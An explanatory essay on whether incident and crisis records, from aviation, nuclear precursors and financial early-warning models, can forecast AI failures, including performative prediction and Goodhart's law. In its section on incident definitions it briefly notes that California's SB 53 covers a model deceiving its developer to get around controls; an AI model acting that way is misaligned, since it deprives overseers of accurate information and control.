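# Using historical crisis and incident data to anticipate failures of AI systems

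## What are incident and crisis records, and why consult them about AI?

An incident record is an organised collection of reports on things that went wrong with a technology, such as air accidents or reactor faults. A crisis record covers larger breakdowns, such as bank collapses and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and usually consists of a few cases that investigators have studied in depth. Engineers and regulators have long used both to judge what might fail next, and some researchers now want to do the same for artificial intelligence.

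An early attempt was the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI that the engineer Sean McGregor began building in late 2018. The idea came from commercial aviation. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2021) argued that the industry owes much of its growing safety to analysing accidents and lesser events and archiving them in a shared database. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI developers had no such "collective memory", so companies kept repeating mistakes in design and deployment.

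The analogy doesn't establish how much of the improvement is due to the archive. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found that the risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold drop (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). McGregor's figure of 81 differs partly because it is measured per mile rather than per boarding. Barnett suggests a mix of causes, including collision-avoidance equipment, better training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. McGregor credits the archive only "in part", which seems right, and also concedes that air accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can use AI in any setting.

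### Three uses of a record

Records can help prevent a repeat, forecast how often failures will occur, or estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster. A collection of records that serves one purpose well may be useless for another.

Preventing a repeat takes the least data. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood instructions in much the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United flight was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), United had warned all its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning pilots at other airlines. A detailed enough description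 of that one case might have saved the TWA flight if it had reached the crew, even without data on how common the error was.

McGregor designed the AI database mainly for this purpose. In the launch post, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network that is about to release automatic translation. The officer searches the archive and finds a case in which software translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was then arrested. The officer cannot rule out another such error, but can at least make sure readers see that the text is labeled as a machine translation.

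That mistranslation is an *incident*: an event in which a system caused harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did. People disagree about how broad the definition should be. McGregor's includes near misses. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* limits incidents to events that cause actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions now in use in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found the same split in law. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, whereas California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody has been harmed. The choice of definition hardly matters to someone trying to prevent a repeat, but it changes how many incidents get counted.

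Forecasting a failure rate requires a count of failures made by a consistent rule and a measure of *exposure*, the amount of activity in which failures could have occurred. Aviation has both. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 accidents per million flights. This is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred among past cases of a given kind.

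A base rate can vary widely with the *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one at hand. IATA's 2025 accident rate was 1.03 per million flights for jets and 4.08 for turboprops. It was 0.72 for IATA's member airlines and 3.09 for other airlines. A passenger on a non-member's turboprop could therefore defend using at least three different base rates. Forecasters still start from such figures and adjust afterwards. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training AI forecasting agents, includes the instruction to anchor on the reference class before looking at specifics, so that a vivid but untypical story does not dominate the forecast. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, describes the same practice among effective human forecasters.

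An *out-of-sample test* checks whether a base rate predicts anything by comparing its forecast with events that were not used to build it. IATA's figures allow a crude test. The 2024 rate of 1.42 accidents per million flights, applied to the number of flights in 2025, predicts 55 accidents, and there were 51. If accidents happen independently of one another, chance alone would typically move a count of that size by about seven, so the forecast did well, though one year is a weak test. IATA's five-year average gives a closer figure of 49, but it is not an out-of-sample forecast because the average includes 2025.

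The same calculation fails for deaths. Scaling up the 244 onboard deaths in 2024 gives a forecast of about 249 for 2025, but the actual number was 394. A single crash, Air India 171, caused 241 of those deaths, and together with one other crash it accounted for over 77% of the year's total. This pattern, in which a few events account for much of the total loss, is called a *heavy tail*. When losses follow it, someone can forecast the number of events quite accurately and still be badly wrong about the harm.

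AI has no equivalent of IATA's denominator. In 2021 a search of McGregor's database for "policing" returned 14 distinct incidents, but McGregor noted that researchers struggled to show how the rate of such incidents was changing. Calculating a rate would require a total, such as the number of police deployments or searches of a face database. The incident count is also uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread across many separate deployments. They describe incident analysis in AI safety as nascent, with most work so far on causes and general patterns and little on forecasting.

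If a disaster has never happened, dividing past occurrences by exposure gives an estimated rate of zero, which is not credible. Analysts can instead study *precursors*, observed events that would have become disasters if specified further failures had occurred. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck and operators misread the signals for a time before stopping the sequence of failures. The plant documented the event but did not tell other plants. A year and a half later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators were confused in a similar way, and part of the core melted.

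The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now quantifies events of this sort through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. Staff screen the event reports that plants must file. For events that might qualify as precursors, they calculate either the probability that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong, or how much a fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A result of at least one in a million generally makes the event a precursor, and at least one in a thousand makes it a "significant" one.

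This requires reports of near misses and a model of the plant good enough to identify what else would have had to fail to cause an accident. Both are in short supply for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, and the National Academy of Engineering warned in 2004 that a reportable precursor may be impossible to define precisely for a new technology, or for one without a quantitative risk analysis.

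### What a forecast takes for granted

A record with large gaps can still help someone avoid repeating a mistake, but a forecaster has to assume that the record represents what happened and that the process that produced it will continue.

Even aviation records are imperfectly representative. IATA counts damage as an accident if the repair costs more than $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower, and it has not adjusted the dollar figure for inflation since 2005. Inflation therefore brings milder damage over the threshold each year, so the published accident rate understates the improvement in safety. Records of causes are also incomplete. States completed reports for only 63% of the investigations they owed for accidents between 2019 and 2023, and for only 19% in Africa. *Reporting bias* is the gap between events and records that arises from who notices,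 reports and publishes. A steady bias does limited damage to a forecast of trends, since a database that always captures a tenth of events will still show whether they are rising. But if journalists take an interest and the share grows to a fifth, recorded incidents will double even if the number of events stays the same. The AI databases are more exposed to this problem than IATA is because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what someone has made public or volunteered. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes much of the companies' silence to liability, since a frank written account of a harm would be valuable to an opposing lawyer.

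The assumption that the process continues is harder to defend, and the main threat to it is *adaptation*, meaning the changes that regulators, firms or users make because of past events or forecasts and that alter later risk. The TWA crash led to a national scheme for reporting near misses, so the skies that produced the crash were not quite the skies in which the next crews flew. Over decades such changes add up. A forecaster who took the death rate of 1968–1977 and applied it to 2018–2022 would have predicted 39 times too many deaths. (A forecast can also provoke the action that proves it wrong.)

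Forecasts can be accurate despite adaptation. Barnett finds that the risk of dying on a flight has dropped by about 7% a year, steadily enough that a forecaster could have projected the decline and been fairly close. But it took half a century of comparable data to show that safety was improving at a regular pace, and no one has a series like that for AI.

Rapid change in what AI systems can do is a separate threat, and it would remain even if nobody learned anything from past failures. Older systems drop out of use, and their successors do new kinds of work and can fail in ways that the record has no category for. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme for sorting incidents by technology, if designed before the transformer (the neural-network architecture behind today's language models), would now put most incidents under "other". Mature industries face new hazards too. IATA's members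 reported 193% more cases of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft's navigation, in 2025 than in 2023, but aviation's long list of hazards has otherwise changed little.

### Old crises as evidence about AI

People who favour consulting old crises argue that organisational failures are the part of a disaster most likely to recur. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reviewed disasters from several industries and concluded that people usually knew of the hazards beforehand and failed to act on them. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold. Soviet leaders pressed for reactors faster than the industry could build them safely, and the test that preceded the Chernobyl explosion ran late into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet their quotas. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's own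 stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department changed the assumptions in its model in response, and about two and a half years later the bank sold those bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Kroll and colleagues see the same rush and distaste for bad news in AI companies, and they reject the idea that AI is so novel that safety has to start from scratch. If they are right, the record of a 1986 shuttle launch is relevant to the release of an AI model, even though the technologies are very different.

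One argument against relying on such histories is that investigators start from a disaster and work backwards. Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, writes that everyone can then spot the warnings with "great retrovisual acuity". Firms that rush and suppress bad news but never suffer a catastrophe do not get a commission of inquiry, so a set of disasters cannot show how often those habits lead to one. Kroll and colleagues themselves write that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in the information technology sector, which makes them a poor guide to which company will fail, or when. It is also difficult to compare AI with earlier technologies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of options for governing AI systems in use, cites an earlier finding that the histories of nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each hold partial lessons for AI,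 but that none supplies a complete template. One of Kroll and colleagues' own cases shows the danger of a bad comparison. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful service on a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety on the 737 MAX. The version on the MAX differed in ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

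## How well have past financial crises predicted later ones?

Economists have tried for decades to forecast financial crises from earlier ones, and they have tested some of those forecasts against later crises. They usually use an *early-warning model*, a statistical model that signals a higher chance of crisis within a stated period, based on measurable conditions.

### Building an early-warning model

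A modeller first needs a rule for what counts as a crisis. In their prominent 1998 model of currency crises, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart built an index from the monthly fall in a country's exchange rate and the monthly loss of its foreign reserves, the funds a central bank can spend to defend its currency. They counted a crisis when the index rose more than three standard deviations above its average.

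According to Berg and Pattillo (1999) in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, the three economists picked 15 indicators, such as export growth, because theory suggested them and monthly figures existed. An indicator gives a signal when its value is extreme compared with the country's own history, for example when credit growth is in its highest 20%. The signal is correct if a crisis follows within 24 months. For each indicator, the economists chose the cut-off that gave the fewest false signals relative to correct ones.

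At any threshold, the model will miss some crises and raise some false alarms. The invented numbers below cover 1,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), 100 of which preceded a crisis.

| | Crisis followed | No crisis followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 40 |
| No alarm | 60 | 860 |

Half of the model's alarms are correct, but it misses 60 of the 100 pre-crisis years. A lower threshold might miss only 25, but with 75 correct alarms and 225 false ones, three in four would be false. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the model in the table classifies 900 of the 1,000 years correctly, and so would a model that never raised an alarm.

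The better threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, use a standard formula:

loss = μ × (share of pre-crisis periods missed) + (1 − μ) × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

The weight μ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the user minds missing a crisis. In the invented example, the loose threshold is better when μ is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 compared with 0.32 for the strict one. When μ is 0.2, the strict threshold's loss falls to 0.16, while the loose one's stays at 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 from never raising an alarm.

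Real thresholds depend on the same preference. In *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021) studied the "credit gap", which is how far a country's ratio of private credit to GDP stands above its long-run trend. International banking regulators recommend it as a guide to how much extra capital banks should hold. For a policymaker who strongly wants to avoid false alarms, the threshold was 12 to 14 percentage points of GDP. The trend has to be estimated, and which of five methods performed best on later data also depended on whether the policymaker feared false alarms or missed crises more.

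### The credit boom as a warning

Tim Geithner, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote after the 2008 crisis that financial crises "cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Predictable Financial Crises*, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They define a danger zone, the "R-zone", in which debt and asset prices are both growing fast.

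A country is in the business danger zone if, over the past three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP (the top fifth of the sample) and share prices have risen by more than roughly 30% after inflation (the top third). It is in the household danger zone if household debt has risen by more than 7.6 points of GDP and house prices by more than roughly 14%. A crisis began within three years in 45% of business cases and 37% of household cases, or about 40% overall. When neither credit nor asset prices had grown unusually fast, the figure was about 7%.

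Debt growth is a weak signal of a crisis unless it is combined with other indicators. A rise of one standard deviation in the growth of total private debt added only about five percentage points to the chance of a crisis within three years.

Still, most danger-zone years were not followed by a crisis within three years. Of the 75 country-years in the business danger zone, 34 preceded a crisis and 41 did not. In the household danger zone, 42 did and 72 did not. One crisis can also count as several successes. Denmark's readings for 2005, 2006 and 2007 all count as correct warnings of its 2008 crisis. Of the 50 crises, 20 came within three years of a business danger zone, and 32 came within three years of either kind. A looser "yellow zone" preceded 41 of the 50, but only a fifth of yellow-zone years preceded a crisis.

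Some of the false alarms were correct but early. The United States was in the household danger zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. The readings for 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms because the crisis came more than three years later, but anyone who acted on them would probably have benefited.

Greenwood and colleagues knew about 2008 when they designed their indicator, so hindsight could have made it look more accurate than it was. When they recalculated the cut-offs using only data available at each date, the extra probability of crisis fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business zone and from 30 to 24 in the household zone. Ending the analysis in 2000 barely changed the business result and strengthened the household one. These checks address hindsight in the cut-offs but not in the choice of variables. Greenwood and colleagues respond that the theory behind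 that choice, in which credit booms lead to busts, was decades old by 2008. This is reasonable, but a forecast published before the event would be better evidence.

Greenwood and colleagues conclude that governments should act early unless governments think false alarms are extremely costly. On the estimate they adopt, a crisis costs around one and a half years of GDP in lasting lost output, while growth after false alarms was close to normal. The evidence on false alarms is weaker than it looks, because normal growth afterwards doesn't show what it would have cost to restrain lending in response. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous estimates of the effects of such policies.

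### Tests on the next crisis

Berg and Pattillo tested how well three models that economists had proposed before 1997 would have predicted the Asian currency crises of that year. They estimated the models on data available by the end of 1996, so hindsight could not improve the predictions.

The model of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart did best. When Berg and Pattillo treated any estimated probability above 25% as an alarm, it raised 83 alarms in 460 monthly observations, and 52 of them (63%) were false. It missed 91 of the 122 observations that preceded a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the observations without an alarm, so the alarms were somewhat informative, but not very. In Thailand, where the Asian crisis began, the estimated risk stayed below 17% throughout 1996. It was above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which was then a crisis country.

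The other two models did no better than guesswork. One, by Frankel and Rose, used annual data on more than 100 developing countries. Its definition of a crash did not register any of the 1997 Asian crises, because the currencies fell late in the year and the annual figures diluted the fall. Bussière (2013) later defended this model in *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* because it classified 90% of observations correctly. But 87% of the observations in Berg and Pattillo's estimate of the original model were quiet, so a model that never raised an alarm would have been right nearly as often.

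The remaining model, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, shows that a model can fit past crises well and still predict later ones poorly. With seven coefficients, it explained 69% of the variation in how badly 20 countries suffered after Mexico's crisis of December 1994. When Berg and Pattillo added three countries and used revised data, the coefficients changed substantially. Even the best variant explained only 5% of the variation in the countries' rankings for 1997. Tornell then published a modified version that fit 1997 but performed poorly on the crises of 1998.

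Guesswork is a low standard of comparison, but it isn't obvious that other forecasters did any better. Berg and Pattillo note that the rating agency Moody's gave no warning about the Asian crisis countries until February 1997, when it put Thailand on negative outlook. They add that currency traders' expectations had not helped to predict crises either.

The results for the 2008 crisis were more discouraging. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) tried to explain why it hit some of 107 countries harder than others. They measured severity by combining changes in GDP, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, and tested more than sixty possible causes, all dated 2006 or earlier. Only the size of the preceding rise in the stock market robustly predicted severity. The causes that didn't included the quality of regulation and the growth of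 house prices. This should have been easier than forecasting, because Rose and Spiegel already knew that there had been a crisis and when it happened.

Rose and Spiegel offer three possible reasons. The causes may have differed between countries, a global shock may have struck regardless of national conditions, or a shock may have spread from one country, probably the United States, to others. Their model left out links between countries, so it could not have detected such spread. Greenwood and colleagues' results suggest that this omission mattered. Adding the worldwide share of countries in the danger zone to their own model raised the variation it explained over three years from under 12% to 19%. Germany, which had a crisis in 2008, was nowhere near the danger zone in 2007, but the expanded model puts its chance of a crisis within three years at 37% because so many other countries were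 in the zone. However, the model was fitted to data that include 2008, so this estimate helps explain the crisis but is weaker evidence that anyone could have foreseen it. Bussière objects to Rose and Spiegel's measure for a different reason, because it combines GDP, shares, ratings and currencies and so lumps together events with different causes.

Machine-learning methods can capture the complicated combinations of conditions that crises could depend on, but they predicted banking crises worse than a much simpler method in a paper by Beutel and colleagues for Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. The researchers compared four machine-learning methods with logit, which adds up weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability. Their data covered 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies since 1970. They fitted the models on earlier data and tested them on the period from mid-2005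 to 2016. The machine-learning methods fitted the earlier data almost perfectly, but their predictions for the later period were worse than logit's and often worse than a naive rule of always or never raising the alarm. Logit would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis for many of the countries.

The likely reason is overfitting. A flexible method can find a pattern that separates a couple of dozen crises from everything else, but much of that pattern is accidental and does not recur.

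Holopainen and Sarlin (2015) had found the opposite in *Toward robust early-warning models*. In their data on 15 EU countries and 15 crises, machine learning beat the conventional methods, and averages of several models did best. Beutel and colleagues built on that study with more crises and a stricter procedure for choosing the models' settings, so their result is somewhat more persuasive. However, two careful comparisons over much the same period should favor the same method unless the data are too limited to show which is better.

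### A 1999 model and the currency falls of 2008

Bussière's own test is more encouraging. In 1999 Bussière and Mulder had published a simple model of which emerging economies were most vulnerable to a currency crisis, estimated on the crises of 1994–95, 1997 and 1998. Bussière applied it to the last four months of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, without changing any of the coefficients:

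crisis index = −20.78 − 0.38 × RER + 0.28 × (STD/R) + 1.67 × (CA/GDP)

The crisis index combines the fall in a country's currency with its loss of reserves, so a higher number means a worse crisis. The three variables are:

- RER, the percentage fall in the currency's real value (its value adjusted for inflation and measured against trading partners) over the previous four years. A currency that has risen has a negative RER, which raises the index.
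- STD/R, short-term debt to foreign banks as a percentage of reserves.
- CA/GDP, the current account deficit as a percentage of GDP. This is roughly how much more a country spends abroad than it earns there.

For Hungary, the published prediction was 24.4 and the actual index was 16.2. Short-term debt at 102% of reserves contributes 28.6 points to the prediction, and a deficit of 5.4% of GDP contributes 9.0. Subtracting the constant leaves 16.8. The other 7.6 points must come from the exchange rate, which implies that the currency had gained about 20% in real terms.

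| Country | Actual index | Predicted index | Actual rank | Predicted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 37.0 | 15.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Russia | 28.0 | −12.7 | 2 | 16 |
| Brazil | 27.1 | 21.9 | 3 | 3 |
| Korea | 20.4 | −4.0 | 4 | 11 |
| Mexico | 19.8 | −9.1 | 5 | 14 |
| Turkey | 19.5 | 27.4 | 6 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 16.3 | 0.6 | 7 | 8 |
| Hungary | 16.2 | 24.4 | 8 | 2 |
| Chile | 14.8 | 14.5 | 9 | 5 |
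| India | 14.6 | −7.9 | 10 | 13 |
| South Africa | 11.6 | −2.4 | 11 | 10 |
| Peru | 11.5 | −5.1 | 12 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 10.7 | 4.7 | 13 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 8.6 | −44.0 | 14 | 19 |
| Argentina | 8.1 | −19.6 | 15 | 17 |
| Colombia | 7.9 | 6.4 | 16 | 6 |
| Philippines | 5.1 | 0.2 | 17 | 9 |
| Thailand | −0.3 | −11.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Venezuela | −17.2 | −41.9 | 19 | 18 |

The predicted indices account for about a third of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.34). The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the countries, is 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match and about 0 a random one. The model puts 64% of the possible pairs of the 19 countries in the right order. That is fairly good for three variables and ten-year-old coefficients, but it still allows large errors, such as ranking Russia sixteenth when it had the second-worst crisis.

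The predicted levels were much less accurate. The average actual index was 13.7 and the average prediction was −2.3. The model underestimated the index for all 19 countries except Hungary and Turkey. Bussière suggests that this was the first global crisis and that contagion between countries, which the model does not include, made it worse everywhere.

This also suggests why a model may still rank countries correctly after conditions change, even when its predicted levels are wrong. Suppose that each country's crisis index is the sum of a shock common to all countries and an amount that depends on the country's own weaknesses. The constant in the 1999 equation reflects the typical shock of the 1990s. The 2008 shock was larger, by roughly 16 points on these figures, so nearly every prediction was too low. But adding 16 points to every country's index does not change their order, and neither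 would doubling the damage from every weakness. The predicted order becomes less reliable when some weaknesses become more damaging relative to others, or when a new one appears that the model does not measure.

That can easily happen, and two of the three models that Berg and Pattillo tested also failed at ranking. The 1999 model closely resembles one of those two, by Sachs, Tornell and Velasco, but it includes the ratio of short-term debt to reserves. None of the three models had used this measure, which attracted attention mainly after the Asian crisis. So economists seem to have learned something from the 1997 crisis that was still useful in 2008.

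There are reasons for caution about this result. Bussière co-wrote the model, and had already seen what happened when choosing to test it and selecting the four-month window. The fit also depends heavily on Venezuela, which had by far the lowest actual index and nearly the lowest prediction. Without Venezuela, the R² falls to about 0.16 and the rank correlation to 0.33. The model was also never meant to predict when a crisis would come. A finance ministry could have used it in mid-2008 to see that Turkey looked more exposed than Thailand, but not to foresee that Lehman was about to fail.

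Bussière argues that even the errors are useful, because a missed crisis points to a cause that the model lacks, and that expert judgement escapes this sort of scrutiny because people rarely write it down in a form that anyone can score. (The paper also answers an "impossibility theorem", the claim that no one can both predict a crisis correctly and prevent it.)

### What finance has that AI lacks

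These modest results come from a field with unusually good records. Greenwood and colleagues had data on 1,281 country-years and 50 crises. Governments and international bodies have published figures on credit, prices and output for decades, using definitions similar enough to compare. Economists disagree about which events were crises, and one leading list includes British crises in 1984 and 1995 that two others leave out. But the main result holds on all three lists.

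AI has no series of this kind. It also has no agreed counterpart to credit growth, which would be a quantity that every developer reports in the same way and that researchers have shown to rise before failures. Finance also has many countries with their own banks and policies, so economists can compare countries that had a boom with countries that did not. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and they replace those models so often that researchers may never observe both a build-up of risk and a failure in the same system.

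The thresholds from finance do not apply reliably across countries, which is a reason to doubt that analysts could use them for AI instead of waiting for AI data. Beltran and colleagues found that credit gaps predict crises much less well in emerging economies than in advanced ones. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, being in the household danger zone raised the three-year chance of a crisis by 30 percentage points in developed countries and by 2 in developing ones, although they had only 106 country-years of data for developing countries.

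## Does a forecast stop working once people act on it?

Economists build early-warning models so that governments can prevent crises, but preventing one makes the model look wrong. Suppose a model correctly detects that a country is heading for a currency crisis, and the government responds by borrowing extra reserves or raising interest rates. If the measures work, whoever scores the model afterwards counts the warning as a false alarm. Bussière set out to answer this "impossibility theorem".

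Despite the name, this is an informal argument, and it holds only if the government believes the warning, acts in time and chooses something that works. If the action only lowers the risk, crises will still follow some warnings. When all the conditions are met, the model's score suffers, and its coefficients may also become inaccurate, because modellers estimated them from data collected before governments acted on its warnings. Re-estimating them doesn't obviously help. Modellers could conclude from the new data that heavy short-term debt is harmless, when it is harmless only because governments now respond to it.

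A public warning can also cause the crisis it predicts. Investors who read that a currency is likely to fall may sell it, and the selling can bring it down even if the country was sound. When the EU was creating the European Systemic Risk Board, which warns of threats to the financial system, officials feared this and wanted to decide case by case whether to publish. A model whose warnings caused crises would have an excellent record of predicting them, but Bussière suggests that one sign of the problem would be crises starting at milder readings than before. Keeping the warnings secret would prevent this, but they can leak, and outsiders can rebuild the model. Bussière therefore leans towards publishing often, so that investors and governments adjust in small steps. That seems sensible for a slow build-up of debt, but it wouldn't help a country that is already fragile when the first warning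 appears.

### Can a public forecast come true?

The worry is much older than early-warning models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and therefore changes the outcome. He thought this separated social forecasts from forecasts of natural events.

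In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true even if people act on it. Suppose a country has a 40% chance of a crisis if the published forecast is zero, and each 10 points of forecast risk leads people to take precautions that cut the actual risk by 2 points. A forecast of 40% is too high because it lowers the risk to 32%, while a forecast of 20% is too low because it lowers the risk only to 36%. A forecast of 33.3% is correct because it lowers the risk to 33.3%. A correct forecast always exists if the risk responds to the forecast without jumps.

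Governments may respond abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose that regulators act whenever the published risk is 30% or more, and that action cuts the real risk from 40% to 20%. A forecast below 30% leads to inaction and a risk of 40%, while a higher one leads to action and a risk of 20%, so no forecast can match the real risk. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can handle such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could toss a coin to choose between 30% and a number just below it. The forecasts would then average about 30% and crises would occur about 30% of the time, although each forecast would be off by about ten percentage points. Perdomo's method also relies on repeated forecasts, and its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of their number.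 Halving that error takes four times as many forecasts, which is difficult in a field with a few dozen crises.

Perdomo's proof is part of *performative prediction*, the machine-learning theory of forecasts that change what they forecast. The theory dates from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, in which the data depend on the model in use. Earlier machine-learning theory had usually assumed that data come from a fixed source whatever the model predicts. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

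A forecaster can sometimes reach a stable model by retraining. In the smooth example above, the forecaster publishes 40%, finds the real risk was 32%, publishes 32%, finds 33.6%, and soon settles at 33.3%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when the model affects the data weakly enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If raising the forecast by 10 points cut the real risk by more than 10 points, each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

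However, stability is only a weak reason to prefer a model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it, even if a different model would have done better on the data resulting from its own use. Perdomo shows that a forecast can match outcomes on average in every group and still explain none of the variation in them. For instance, a forecast of 50% might cause every outcome to have a 50% chance of happening, when another forecast would have made the outcomes easy to predict.

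Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. A doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to influence events. A finance ministry mostly wants to influence events, so it would accept a poor accuracy score for its model if the warnings led to fewer crises. It would, however, need to be able to tell a prevented crisis from a baseless warning.

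### Lucas, Goodhart and Daníelsson

Economists reached related conclusions from the failure of policies that relied on past statistics. By the early 1970s, the main econometric models implied that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In 1976, Robert Lucas showed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* how the data could contain such a pattern even if no government could exploit it.

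In one of Lucas's examples, sellers produce more when the price of their own good rises relative to other prices, but they can't observe the general price level immediately. They therefore partly mistake unexpected inflation for stronger demand and produce more. As long as average inflation stays the same, economists see a steady relationship between inflation and output. If the government then raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect it and stop producing the extra output.

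The *Lucas critique* is that people base their decisions on the policy they expect, so a change of policy alters the behaviour that the model summarises. Lucas still thought forecasting was possible, because behaviour usually adapts slowly, and he praised the short-term record of the same models. A temporary income-tax surcharge is one exception, since it would immediately raise the share of after-tax income that people spend. Lucas proposed estimating how behaviour varies with the policy rule and announcing the rule in advance, because nobody can forecast how people will react to a policy they don't know about.

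Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, had observed more roughly in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". In the early 1970s central banks hoped to control inflation by controlling the money supply. Each tended to target whichever measure of money had moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and incomes had broken down, and those the banks had relied on seemed to have broken down the most. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited evidence, and adds that authorities may distort the figures, or overlook others doing so, to claim that they met a target.

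Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses the example of wedding rings. Ring sales might predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. Steele considers Goodhart's law more pessimistic than the Lucas critique, because the critique leaves room for forecasts that model people's reactions.

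In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Jón Daníelsson (2002) applied the idea to the models that banks use to measure risk, in particular value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank should exceed only on a small share of days. Market prices depend on how traders behave, so statistics from calm periods are of little use in a crisis. Daníelsson's version of the law, as Bussière quotes it, is that "a risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes". Daníelsson adds that regulating by value-at-risk may in some cases increase the danger, both to single banks and to the system. For example, many banks with similar models could find that their measured risk has risen on the same day and all sell, which pushes prices down further.

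These arguments predict different errors in an early-warning model. When a government prevents a crisis, the model's warning counts as a false alarm, but the indicator was right and should stay in use. Goodhart's law is more likely to produce a missed crisis. If regulators capped bank lending, for example, borrowers might turn to lenders outside the cap, and the official figure for bank credit would stay stable while debt kept growing. The indicator would then need replacing. In Daníelsson's case, the model's users help to create the crisis. Performative prediction can cover much of this, including self-fulfilling forecasts, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) rejects the idea that it merely repackages Goodhart's law. Research on performative prediction mainly looks for models that perform well on the data they themselves bring about.

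### Bussière's replies

Bussière answers the impossibility argument partly by pointing out that governments often ignore warnings. Few currency crises followed those of Argentina and Turkey in the early 2000s, so many researchers and institutions moved on to other work, and by 2008 hardly anyone was paying attention to the models. Even a government that believes a warning may not act. Reserves cost money to borrow, asking the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for help carries a stigma, and voters can't see the crisis that a painful reform would prevent. In earlier work, Bussière and Mulder found that elections and unstable governments helped explain currency crises.

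These points are realistic, but as Bussière concedes, they explain only how a forecast can stay correct when the crisis isn't prevented. If a government ignores a correct warning, the crisis happens as predicted, so nobody has both predicted and avoided it. The replies do show that the problem is one of degree. Forecasters can treat the government's reaction as one more uncertain event, which is why Bussière recommends adding political variables to the models.

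Bussière also says that if governments were heeding the models, there would be fewer crises, the models would struggle to explain the remaining ones, and indicators such as reserves would improve. Countries did build up reserves in the 2000s, and some with large reserves still came under pressure in 2008. The 1999 model had helped to support the IMF's advice on how much to hold. This suggests that governments were heeding the models, but countries also accumulate reserves for other reasons, such as holding down their exchange rates. The 1999 model still ranked the currency falls of 2008 moderately well, so governments' reactions had not made it useless.

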